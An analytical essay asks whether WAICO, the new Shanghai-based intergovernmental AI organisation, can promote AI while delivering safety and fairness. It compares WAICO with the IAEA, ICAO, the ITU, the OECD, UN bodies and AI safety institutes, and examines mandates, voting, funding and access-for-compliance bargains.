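# Can intergovernmental AI organisations that promote AI also deliver safety and fairness?

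## What these organisations are and what they promise

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an international body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, among them China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The members want to develop AI together, spread it to countries that have little of it and agree on how to govern it. Their cooperation is also meant to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

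The English summary of the agreement in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) gives the aim as developing AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". This is a weaker commitment than a promise that AI will be safe and fair, since a technology can move in a safe direction for years and still be dangerous. Before WAICO, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) had already called for promoting AI while ensuring that it is safe, reliable, controllable and fair.

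In the twentieth century, governments made similar promises about nuclear energy, air travel and telecommunications, and gave the work to three organisations that still exist: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

### Organisations, mandates and rules

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states set up, usually by treaty. Unlike a summit or a round of talks, it has its own organs and staff. In the IAEA, for example, every member state has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. A smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions between meetings, and a Director General heads the permanent staff, or secretariat. Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, forbids the staff to take instructions from any government and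 commits members not to try to influence them.

Such a body can do only what its members have authorised it to do, and these authorised tasks are its mandate. A promotional mandate is the legal task of developing a technology, spreading it or widening access to it. An organisation that also has a safety task has a dual mandate.

An organisation can have a mandate to act on a subject without the power to command anyone. A state that ignores a binding rule breaks international law, but it is free to decline a recommendation. States can take on binding duties in the founding treaty, let one of the organisation's organs adopt binding rules later, or accept conditions in exchange for something they want, such as a reactor. These arrangements don't guarantee that anyone will check compliance or respond to a breach. A recommendation can matter more than a binding rule if banks, insurers or other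 governments refuse to deal with those who disregard it.

### Kinds of safety, senses of fairness

A safety commitment is a promise to prevent harm from a technology, and AI can cause harm in different ways. In an accident, a system does its ordinary job badly, as when a diagnostic model misses tumours or control software brings down a power grid. In a loss of control, an AI system acts towards goals its operators did not choose, and they cannot stop or correct it. In misuse, the system works as designed, but a person uses it to cause harm, for instance to break into a hospital's network or to help make a pathogen.

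The remedies for accidents and misuse differ, and they can conflict. Testing and technical standards reduce accidents, while the usual measures against misuse are limiting who gets access and monitoring what they do with it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outside researchers can examine it for faults, but criminals can strip out its safeguards. An organisation that encourages open release may therefore help prevent accidents but make misuse worse. WAICO's agreement also limits its work to civilian AI, which excludes military uses.

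Japan's nuclear power programme succeeded at one kind of safety and failed at another. Japan opened its nuclear material to IAEA inspection in the 1970s, and the agency has never found that Japan diverted any of it to weapons. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Accounting for plutonium does not protect a plant from a tsunami, and the agency had no authority to order a higher sea wall.

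Fairness is, if anything, a looser word. It can mean an equal voice for states in decisions, fair access to the technology, or non-discriminatory treatment of the people on whom governments and companies use it. WAICO's agreement deals mainly with the first two. In an article-by-article reading of the agreement, the international law professor Magliveras (2026) lists among its purposes an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI and, separately, bridging the "AI divide" through wider access. Non-discrimination here concerns the conditions in which AI develops, so it does not obviously promise anything to a person refused a loan by an algorithm. Such a person might try to rely on the agreement's language about ethical AI and a human-centred approach.

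Voice has more than one meaning. Some organisations give each state one vote, while others, such as the World Bank, weight votes by financial stake. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note, draws on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes to separate how votes are distributed from whether they produce binding decisions. In a body that can only make recommendations, a small state may have the same vote as a large one, but that vote gives it very little influence over what the large state does.

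An equal vote in ICAO does not guarantee a country's airline a landing slot in the market it most wants. Each member has one vote in the organisation's Assembly, and the preamble of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, contains the principle of "equality of opportunity" in air transport. But Abeyratne, writing on air law, points out that the drafters never defined "opportunity", and that the treaty bars scheduled international services from entering a state's airspace without that state's permission.

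Giving a state access to AI does not ensure that its people are treated fairly. Suppose an organisation gives a welfare ministry a free model and trains its officials to use it. If the model wrongly rejects claims from speakers of a minority language, some citizens will be worse off than before.

Other work on international AI governance also separates safety from access. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with specialists on older institutions, has separate headings for severe risks, for "inclusive progress", meaning broad access to AI's benefits, and for making national regulations work together. Microsoft sells AI around the world and has an interest in the second and third. The scheme is still helpful, but its heading for severe risks covers both help with biological weapons, which is a problem of misuse, and increasingly autonomous systems, which raise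 the possibility of losing control. A body that handled one of these well might have no competence in the other.

### Credibility and delivery

A promise is credible when others have reason to expect its maker to keep it even when doing so goes against the maker's interests. Suppose a company is about to release a dangerous model, and its home state pays a large share of an organisation's budget. Would the secretariat publicly call the model dangerous, and would the other members back the secretariat? People have to judge this before the promise is tested, using evidence such as the organisation's legal powers, where its money comes from, who can block a decision, and what its members stand to lose by breaking their word.

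Delivery can be judged afterwards. Credibility and delivery often go together, but not always. A promise with nothing behind it can survive for a long time because nobody has had a reason to break it, and its makers may then take credit for luck. A credible promise can also fail, even if the members were sincere and well equipped, because the technical problem was too hard for them. WAICO was founded so recently that there is almost nothing to judge except its credibility. The older organisations can be judged on decades of delivery or failure to deliver.

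An organisation can deliver by one measure and not by another. The easiest things to count are the documents and services it produces, such as standards published, officials trained and equipment shipped. A second measure is what states and firms do in response, such as whether a government writes the standard into law and hires inspectors, or whether a company delays a product. The third is the results that people care about, which are fewer harms or smaller gaps between countries.

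Publishing a new runway safety standard is an output. If airports rebuild their runways to match it, conduct has changed, and if fewer aircraft overrun, there is less harm. The same distinctions apply to access. An organisation can run a hundred AI courses for civil servants without any ministry adopting a useful system. Ministries can also adopt systems while the gap between rich and poor countries grows, because the rich countries are adopting them faster.

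Outputs alone are weak evidence, because an organisation can always produce more of them to look busy. Final results matter most but are hard to attribute. Flying became much safer over the past half century, but better engines, radar and pilot training would have brought about some of that improvement without international standards. Conduct is often the most informative of the three, particularly when a state or firm did something expensive that it had earlier resisted. Even then, it helps to know what other pressures it faced at the time.

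### The founding promises of the IAEA, ICAO and the ITU

The IAEA is the closest of the three to a pure dual mandate. Article II of its Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, gives the agency two objectives: to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Protection against accidents appears in Article III, among the agency's functions rather than its objectives, as an authority to establish safety standards. The same article contains the fairness commitments, which are mostly about access. The agency must bear in mind the special needs of the "under-developed areas of the world", and it may not attach political conditions to its help that are incompatible with the Statute.

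The IAEA's authority over a state depends on whether the state has asked it for something. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's safety standards apply to its own operations, to projects that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied, and otherwise only where states request them. The same holds for safeguards, the declarations, accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. In a project it assists, the agency can examine a reactor's design, require health and safety measures and send in inspectors. If the state does not correct a breach, the agency's Board can cut off assistance, call for the return of materials and report the matter to the UN Security Council. A state that builds a reactor with its own money and know-how has none of these obligations under the Statute alone. Most states now accept safeguards on all their nuclear material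 because they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires this of members without nuclear weapons. No treaty of similar reach makes the agency's safety standards compulsory.

Even ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, combines promotion with safety. In its preamble, as published by PacLII, an online library of Pacific legal materials, the governments agree that civil aviation should develop "in a safe and orderly manner". Article 44, which sets out ICAO's aims, begins with "safe and orderly growth", which describes safety as a quality of that growth. The same list later includes the safety of flight, avoiding discrimination between states and, as ICAO's *Competition in international air transport* also notes, every member's right to "a fair opportunity to operate international airlines". The article does not rank these aims for cases where they conflict.

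ICAO works mainly by setting technical standards, on matters from pilot licences to runway markings. A member that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard may depart from it, but Article 38 obliges it to notify ICAO of the difference immediately. Members still have a reason to comply, because Article 33 lets other states refuse to recognise a country's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if its requirements fall below the minimum standards. An airline from a state with lax rules can therefore lose access to foreign airports. ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or open a route. It later began to audit how well states supervise aviation, but states remain responsible for that supervision.

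The ITU is by far the oldest. European governments founded it in Paris in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it became a UN agency after the Second World War. Its present constitution (ITU 1992), in force since 1994, opens its list of purposes with cooperation for the "improvement and rational use" of telecommunications. Safety has a narrower role in the ITU than in the other two bodies. The ITU's functions under Article 1 include protecting life through cooperation between telecommunication services, which in practice means such things as keeping distress frequencies clear. The fairness commitment again concerns access. The ITU is to promote cheap credit for extending service to the most isolated areas of countries.

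The union has three sectors, and its power over members differs in each. The Radiocommunication Sector manages the radio spectrum and satellite orbits, including the orbital positions that poorer states feared richer ones would fill first. Its Radio Regulations are binding because two countries transmitting on the same frequency can ruin each other's signal. The Standardization Sector issues recommendations, which companies and governments mostly follow because equipment that doesn't follow them may not connect to anything. The Development Sector offers technical cooperation in the form of equipment, training and advice, which states are free to decline. In the opening line of the ITU constitution, which applies to all three sectors, members recognise "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication". The union can tell a government that its transmitter is breaking the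 rules and ask it to stop, but it cannot switch the transmitter off.

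## The AI bodies as they stand in December 2026

No worldwide organisation has powers over AI like those of the ITU over radio frequencies or the IAEA over nuclear material. WAICO is the only one with a founding treaty devoted to AI, and that treaty did not appear to be in force in early December 2026. The United Nations, the ITU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, issue reports, standards and advice on AI that governments are free to ignore. A network of national AI safety institutes tests models but has no treaty.

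### WAICO from proposal to treaty

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO and a thirteen-point plan for international work on AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. In July 2026, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement.

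President Xi Jinping announced the new organisation on 17 July, the day after the signing, as China's answer to the call of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. They brought the number of signatories to 37, and it had reached 38 by 9 November.

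Chinese officials call all 38 signatories founding members, but a state must ratify the agreement before it owes WAICO a contribution or has a vote in it. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree on 18 November, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site Vesti. In treaty law acceptance has the same effect as ratification, although Russia's foreign ministry still had to notify China. No third ratification had become public by early December, so the agreement seems to have been one state short of entering into force.

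China's foreign ministry also treated WAICO as unfinished. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 9 November that China would push to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to 曹 and 孙.

### What the agreement allows WAICO to do

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Two of them, a fair environment and wider access, are the basis of its fairness commitments. The other two are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, and to deal collectively with AI's risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". On paper, this ranks safety higher than the IAEA Statute does, since the Statute lists protection against accidents only among the agency's functions.

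Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. Magliveras counts six and remarks that they overlap with WAICO's purposes. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, help them build AI skills and capacity, and align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem, promote global AI governance that converges with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations.

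The matching platform is the most clearly promotional of these. If a health ministry in Laos wants software to read chest X-rays and a company in Shenzhen sells it, WAICO can connect them. The platform's description includes no requirement to check first whether the software misses tumours in Laotian patients.

WAICO's function on rules and standards could cover safety, but technical standards can just as easily serve compatibility, and the agreement specifically mentions interoperability. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, summarises WAICO's main functions as harmonising standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open source. The notice lists safe and ethical AI as an objective but attaches no function to it. The functions that Magliveras lists do not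 include testing models, collecting accident reports or warning governments about a dangerous system.

The drafters may not have seen this as a gap. In an assessment published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, analysts find that WAICO treats safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. On that view, a training course for officials is already safety work. Such a course may well improve safety where the danger is an official who trusts a bad model, but it would do much less about a model that its developer cannot control.

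The civilian limit narrows the safety task further. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's, but WAICO is allowed to address only the first use.

### Members' duties on safety

None of the published accounts of the agreement mentions a duty on members to report on their AI systems, admit inspectors or meet a safety standard. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes aims and principles but no such duty. Magliveras, an international lawyer, goes through the main articles and would hardly have left out a power of inspection. The obligation he singles out is paying the annual contribution.

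This leaves WAICO with weaker powers than the older organisations started with. ICAO's members must at least give notice when they depart from a standard, and the IAEA can inspect the projects it supplies. WAICO could copy the IAEA's arrangement without amending its treaty, for instance by admitting to its matching platform only AI systems that had passed an independent test. Suppliers who wanted to reach the platform's customers would then have a reason to submit to testing. So far nobody has announced such a condition.

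Magliveras is more hopeful about WAICO's legal potential. He imagines it producing "hard law" for AI, in the form of binding principles and guidelines, without needing another treaty. But he does not point to an article in which WAICO's members agree to obey its decisions on AI. The Council can settle internal matters such as the budget, but without clear words in the treaty, it almost certainly could not order a member to stop a company from releasing a model.

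### The Council and its voting rule

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Under Article 6, the Council makes the decisions and elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Chairperson's powers have not been settled, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to define them. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions, and the Council may admit observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

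The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a safety committee. WAICO's treaty does not provide for a smaller board, like the IAEA's, to supervise the staff between plenary sessions.

Article 7 requires two thirds of all member states for a quorum. The Council must first try for consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of two thirds is about 44 percent, or slightly more after rounding up to whole states, so a minority of the membership can decide for everyone.

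| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The figures assume that everyone present votes. Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes in an organisation of 29 members and one vote in an organisation of three, but these are mistakes because both fall short of two thirds. Thirteen out of 20 is 65 percent, and one out of two is 50 percent.

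Many international bodies do not count an abstaining state as "voting". If WAICO's Council adopts the same practice, abstentions will lower the number of votes needed to pass a decision. If 26 of the 38 members attended and eight abstained, eighteen would vote and twelve of them, less than a third of the membership, could carry the decision. A single vote could be enough if all the other members present abstained.

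The rule gives no state a veto. With all 38 members present and voting, it takes 13 to block a proposal, so China would need 12 allies to block one and 25 to pass one. This is about as strong a commitment to equal voice as a voting rule can provide. A proposal to impose safety duties on AI developers could also pass over China's objection, though the question of its legal force would remain.

Voting matters most at the beginning. If the agreement enters into force with three parties, two of them can form a quorum and, if they agree, adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before the other 35 signatories have a vote. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. Signatories that join later could change those rules, but only with a two-thirds majority of their own. The problem would disappear if more signatories ratified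 quickly.

### Money, membership and withdrawal

Members pay annual contributions under Article 9, on a scale that the Council sets. The scale is based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, and may take account of a member's development and capacity to pay. Members in each UPU class pay a fixed number of units. Magliveras counts ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and finds it unclear why WAICO's founders chose this model.

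Compared with a UN-style scale, the UPU's contribution model would reduce China's share of WAICO's costs and make poorer members pay more. A country in the UPU's top class pays roughly fifty times as much as one in the lowest ordinary class. Under the scale for the UN's regular budget, the largest payer owes 22 percent and the poorest countries 0.001 percent each, a ratio of 22,000 to one. A scale like that would have left China paying for most of WAICO, given its other members.

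However, assessed contributions need not be WAICO's main source of money. Article 9 also lets it take funds from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, as well as revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort or restrict the organisation's purposes. So an AI developer could pay for a WAICO training programme that uses the developer's own model, provided the Council decided that this did not distort WAICO's purposes. The clause on project revenue, which Magliveras takes to cover paid services, gives WAICO a financial reason to go ahead with projects. CEIAS found that little was known about how WAICO's funding would work in practice.

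Article 10 opens membership to every state without setting criteria, and the Council approves applications. A government can therefore join without an AI law or safety institute. It can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid amounts. A member that disliked a future safety rule could leave easily, though it would lose access to WAICO's programmes.

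### Who is in WAICO and who is not

The first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. South Africa, Kenya and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations were among them. This wide membership suits an organisation that aims to spread AI, because many of these countries have little computing power and few AI companies of their own.

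The organisation's membership makes it poorly suited to controlling the most capable models. The United States, Britain, the European Union and India are not members. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier, and the leading American developers answer to a government that has no seat in the Council.

The United States, the EU and India have different reasons for staying out of WAICO. Basu notes that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 treats diplomacy mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which makes US membership of a body based in Shanghai very unlikely. How much influence China has over WAICO is disputed. The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act of 2024, and according to an article on Ludovika, the website of Hungary's University of Public Service, this approach probably cannot be reconciled with WAICO's. Ludovika also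 cites the membership of Pakistan, which relies heavily on Chinese weapons, as a reason for India to stay out.

European states have also worked on a different treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and creates legal obligations, but by Magliveras's count fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it.

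### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United States, China, India and the EU's members all belong to the United Nations. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and produce a yearly summary for governments. The summary may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel's job is close to that of the UN's climate panel. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so it has no means of obtaining evidence of a dangerous capability that a developer keeps to itself.

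The Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI and the gap in capacity between countries, so both safety and fair access are up for discussion. Each session results in a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Money for both bodies comes mainly from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

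Neither body can adopt a rule, and General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. Magliveras concludes that these initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation", and he reports no discussion at the UN of an AI treaty. States could still negotiate one whenever they choose. But in February 2026 the United States voted against even appointing the panel's members, which suggests it would oppose a proposal for inspectors.

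The UN has promoted AI as well. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that ties AI to sustainable development. According to Basu, China and Zambia co-chair a group of eighty countries and UN entities that organises events on building AI capacity. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a recommendation on AI ethics, which is also voluntary.

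WAICO's agreement commits it to convergence with this UN process. Basu expects China to use WAICO to form a common position among its members before taking it to UN debates. Magliveras thinks the scientific panel could hardly leave out WAICO's work if it ever had to draft a legal instrument. In both cases WAICO would influence global rules through the UN, where states that did not join WAICO would also have a say.

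### The ITU's work on AI

The ITU has promoted AI since 2017 through AI for Good, a programme of summits, competitions and training to find uses for AI in areas such as health, farming and disaster response. Its Standardization Sector also writes technical recommendations, such as Y.3172 (2019), which describes how to build machine learning into telecommunications networks. It covers where the data come from, where a model runs and how its output reaches the equipment it controls. The sector also works on ways to show whether a picture or video is authentic, which is a safety task in the sense of preventing misuse.

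Like the ITU's other recommendations, these are voluntary. The binding Radio Regulations would apply to an AI system that caused radio interference, as they would to any other source, but they do not cover whether the system deceives its users or helps someone attack a power grid.

In 2022 the ITU's member states adopted the union's first resolution devoted to AI, but they kept the work within its existing telecommunications mandate and did not make it an AI regulator. They did this in Bucharest at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which brings all members together every four years and can amend the ITU's constitution. The next conference, scheduled for Doha in November 2026, offered members another chance to change the mandate. Member states choose how much to contribute to the ITU's budget, and companies that join its sectors also pay. With 194 member states, including both the United States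 and China, the ITU has a far wider membership than WAICO, but the Bucharest conference left it with only a narrow safety task on AI.

### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's 38 members include the United States, Japan and much of Europe, but not China. Governments that adhere to its 2019 Recommendation on AI support principles on inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and agree to encourage investment in AI research. So the OECD too combines promotion with safety and fairness. The fairness applies to people as well as states, because the principles cover discrimination and privacy.

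A 2024 revision of the OECD's AI recommendation added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that threatens to cause undue harm. Few international texts come closer to addressing loss of control. But OECD recommendations are not legally binding. Members monitor one another's policies and publish comparisons, so a government that falls behind may be embarrassed but faces no penalty.

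The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate group of governments and experts who worked on practical AI projects. In 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's, and it now has more than 40 members, including India and several other non-OECD countries. SESEC calls WAICO a "developing-country-oriented counterpart" to the partnership. The comparison fits their work promoting AI, but WAICO is based on a treaty and will have its own budget and secretariat, while the partnership depends on the OECD's staff.

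The OECD also runs the nearest thing to an international reporting system for frontier developers. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they test their models, manage risks and protect their models from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions follow a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Several of the large American developers took part in the first round. Participation is voluntary and the OECD does not inspect companies to verify their answers, so a developer with something to hide can answer selectively or decline to take part.

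### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has a much narrower job than any of these bodies. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and brought together government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the network's central task remained measuring what advanced models can do and how they fail.

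Its members compare their methods and sometimes test the same systems together. In a 2025 exercise, several institutes ran common tests in different languages on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. They looked at whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and whether the results depended on how each institute ran the test. An inspection system would need this slow technical work, because inspectors must agree on how to measure something before they can show that anyone has broken a limit on it.

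The network doesn't have to persuade countries to adopt AI or find customers for it, so it avoids the most direct conflict in a dual mandate. But some of the governments that fund its member institutes are also keen to promote their own AI industries. The network has no founding treaty, no binding votes and no mandatory contributions from members. An institute usually needs the developer's cooperation to get access to a model and to have any serious fault it finds fixed. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and fine them, but only under EU law and for models on the European market.

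Most countries have no institute in the network. Kenya was the only African founding member, and China did not join. The network is better equipped than WAICO for safety testing, but it gives most of WAICO's members no voice and no help obtaining AI.

### The bodies side by side

The table covers work on AI only. "Binding powers" means the power to impose duties on governments or developers.

| Body | Promotional task | Safety task | Fairness task | Binding powers | Funding | Membership |
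|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Match supply and demand; build capacity; support open source | Address risks together; align rules and standards | Equal votes; wider access; non-discriminatory environment for development | None known | Assessed contributions; outside gifts and project revenue | 38 signatories; China and Russia known to have ratified or accepted |
| UN scientific panel | None directly; it assesses opportunities | Assess evidence on risks | Balanced choice of experts | None | Mainly existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | 40 experts serving personally |
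| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss capacity building | Discuss safe and trustworthy AI | Open to all UN members | None | Mainly existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | All UN member states; others take part |
| ITU | AI for Good; training; standards for AI in networks | Standards, including some on authentic media | Help for poorer countries; equal votes | None specific to AI | Contributions that members choose; company fees | 194 states; companies in its sectors |
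| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Encourage research, investment and use | Principles; voluntary company reporting | Principles on human rights and inclusive growth | None | Members' contributions and voluntary funds | 38 OECD members; more than 40 in the partnership |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None | Develop and compare tests of advanced models | Little beyond testing in several languages | None as a network | Each government pays for its own institute | Ten founding members, including the EU |

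## The case for joining development with safety and fairness

People who want the same organisation to spread AI and keep it safe have two main arguments. The first is that countries will accept safety duties in exchange for the technology. The second is that countries with advanced AI owe the rest of the world access to it and a say in the rules. Supporters often make both arguments at once, although the two imply different responses to a country that breaks the rules.

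### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear version of the bargain goes back to *Atoms for Peace*, a speech that US President Eisenhower (1953) gave to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for farming, medicine and, in particular, electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". He also warned that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". If so, secrecy could offer only temporary protection.

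Eisenhower's speech did not yet propose an exchange, because it stated no duties for the countries receiving nuclear material. The burden fell on the nuclear powers, whose stockpiles would shrink. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without a worldwide system of inspection, which the Soviet Union and the United States had failed to agree on.

The IAEA Statute added the duties three years later. It makes safeguards and a promise of peaceful use conditions of the agency's help. Before approving a project under Article XI, the Board of Governors has to consider whether the project's health and safety standards are adequate, whether the agency is distributing its resources equitably and what under-developed areas need. The Board therefore considers promotion, safety and fairness in one decision. Under Article XVIII, a country that leaves the agency is still bound by its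 obligations under project agreements.

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), extended the bargain beyond individual projects. Article III requires safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons and forbids suppliers to send those countries nuclear material, or specialised equipment for making it, without safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

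An inalienable right is an odd thing to offer in exchange for compliance, because it can't be withheld from a country that doesn't comply. The drafters partly dealt with this by requiring countries to exercise the right in conformity with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. But the treaty has no procedure for taking back a reactor, so any return of equipment depends on the IAEA Statute or the supplier's contract. A party can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Historians and political scientists still dispute whether nuclear assistance restrained the countries that received it.

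### The bargain in numbers

The bargain is meant to give countries with little AI of their own a reason to accept safety duties. They may otherwise refuse, because the duties burden the country that accepts them while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Countries that have the technology can offer access to it, and if the access is valuable enough, joining becomes better than refusing. After joining, a country is expected to keep to its duties because it would lose the access if it broke them.

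Suppose a country gains 2 units a year from other members' safety measures, because fewer accidents cross its borders and it gets early warnings about dangerous models. Paying inspectors, testing systems and delaying some products costs it 5 units a year, after subtracting whatever safety it gains at home. An agreement on safety alone would leave it 3 units worse off, so it would stay out. If the agreement also gave it access to models and computing power worth 4 units a year, it would be 1 unit better off (2 + 4 − 5) and would join.

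The example assumes that the country gets the 2 units only as a member. If other countries were going to make AI safer anyway, it could get those units without joining, and joining would leave it 1 unit worse off (4 − 5 = −1). The bargain therefore works best when some of the safety benefits, such as warnings and security fixes, go only to members, or when the other countries will not act unless this one does too.

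Even a country that has good reason to join may have a better reason to cheat.

| What the country does | Others' safety | Access | Cost of complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joins a safety-only agreement and complies | 2 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| Joins an agreement with access and complies | 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| Joins, breaks the rules and keeps access | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
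| Joins, breaks the rules and loses access | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Joins, breaks the rules and loses both benefits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the organisation cannot withdraw access, the country gets 6 by breaking the rules and 1 by following them. So the bargain secures compliance only if the organisation can withdraw access. With these numbers, even that isn't enough, because a country that breaks the rules and loses access still gets 2, more than the 1 it gets by following them. The country complies only if it would also lose the members' warnings and fixes, or if access is worth more than the 5 units it saves by breaking the rules.

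The organisation must also find the breach. Let *p* be the chance that it does so and then acts. If a country that gets caught loses both benefits, cheating is worth 6 × (1 − *p*) on average. This is less than 1, the value of complying, only when *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent, which is a high rate for a new inspectorate. In general, *p* has to exceed what the country gives up by complying divided by everything it would lose if caught. If access were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to about 42 percent.

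### Proposals for AI

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They suggested that countries could get access to AI technology or computing power if they joined a safety regime. Governments might also refuse AI imports from countries that an international body had not certified.

But Ho and colleagues assigned the two jobs to different institutions. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, while a "Frontier AI Collaborative" would obtain advanced AI and distribute it. The bargain needs a link between access and compliance, but two organisations could provide that link by sharing information, so the bargain alone does not show that a single organisation should do both jobs.

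A year later, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title alludes to Eisenhower's speech, set out a fuller version. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of states that would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and keep advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing from countries outside the agreement. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the other two commitments.

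Under *Chips for Peace*, the countries that gain most from AI would have to pay for sharing its benefits. Recipients would help design the sharing from the start and could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity and cash. Other members and experts from a central organisation would check compliance. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. This is similar to the arrangement in the last row of the table.

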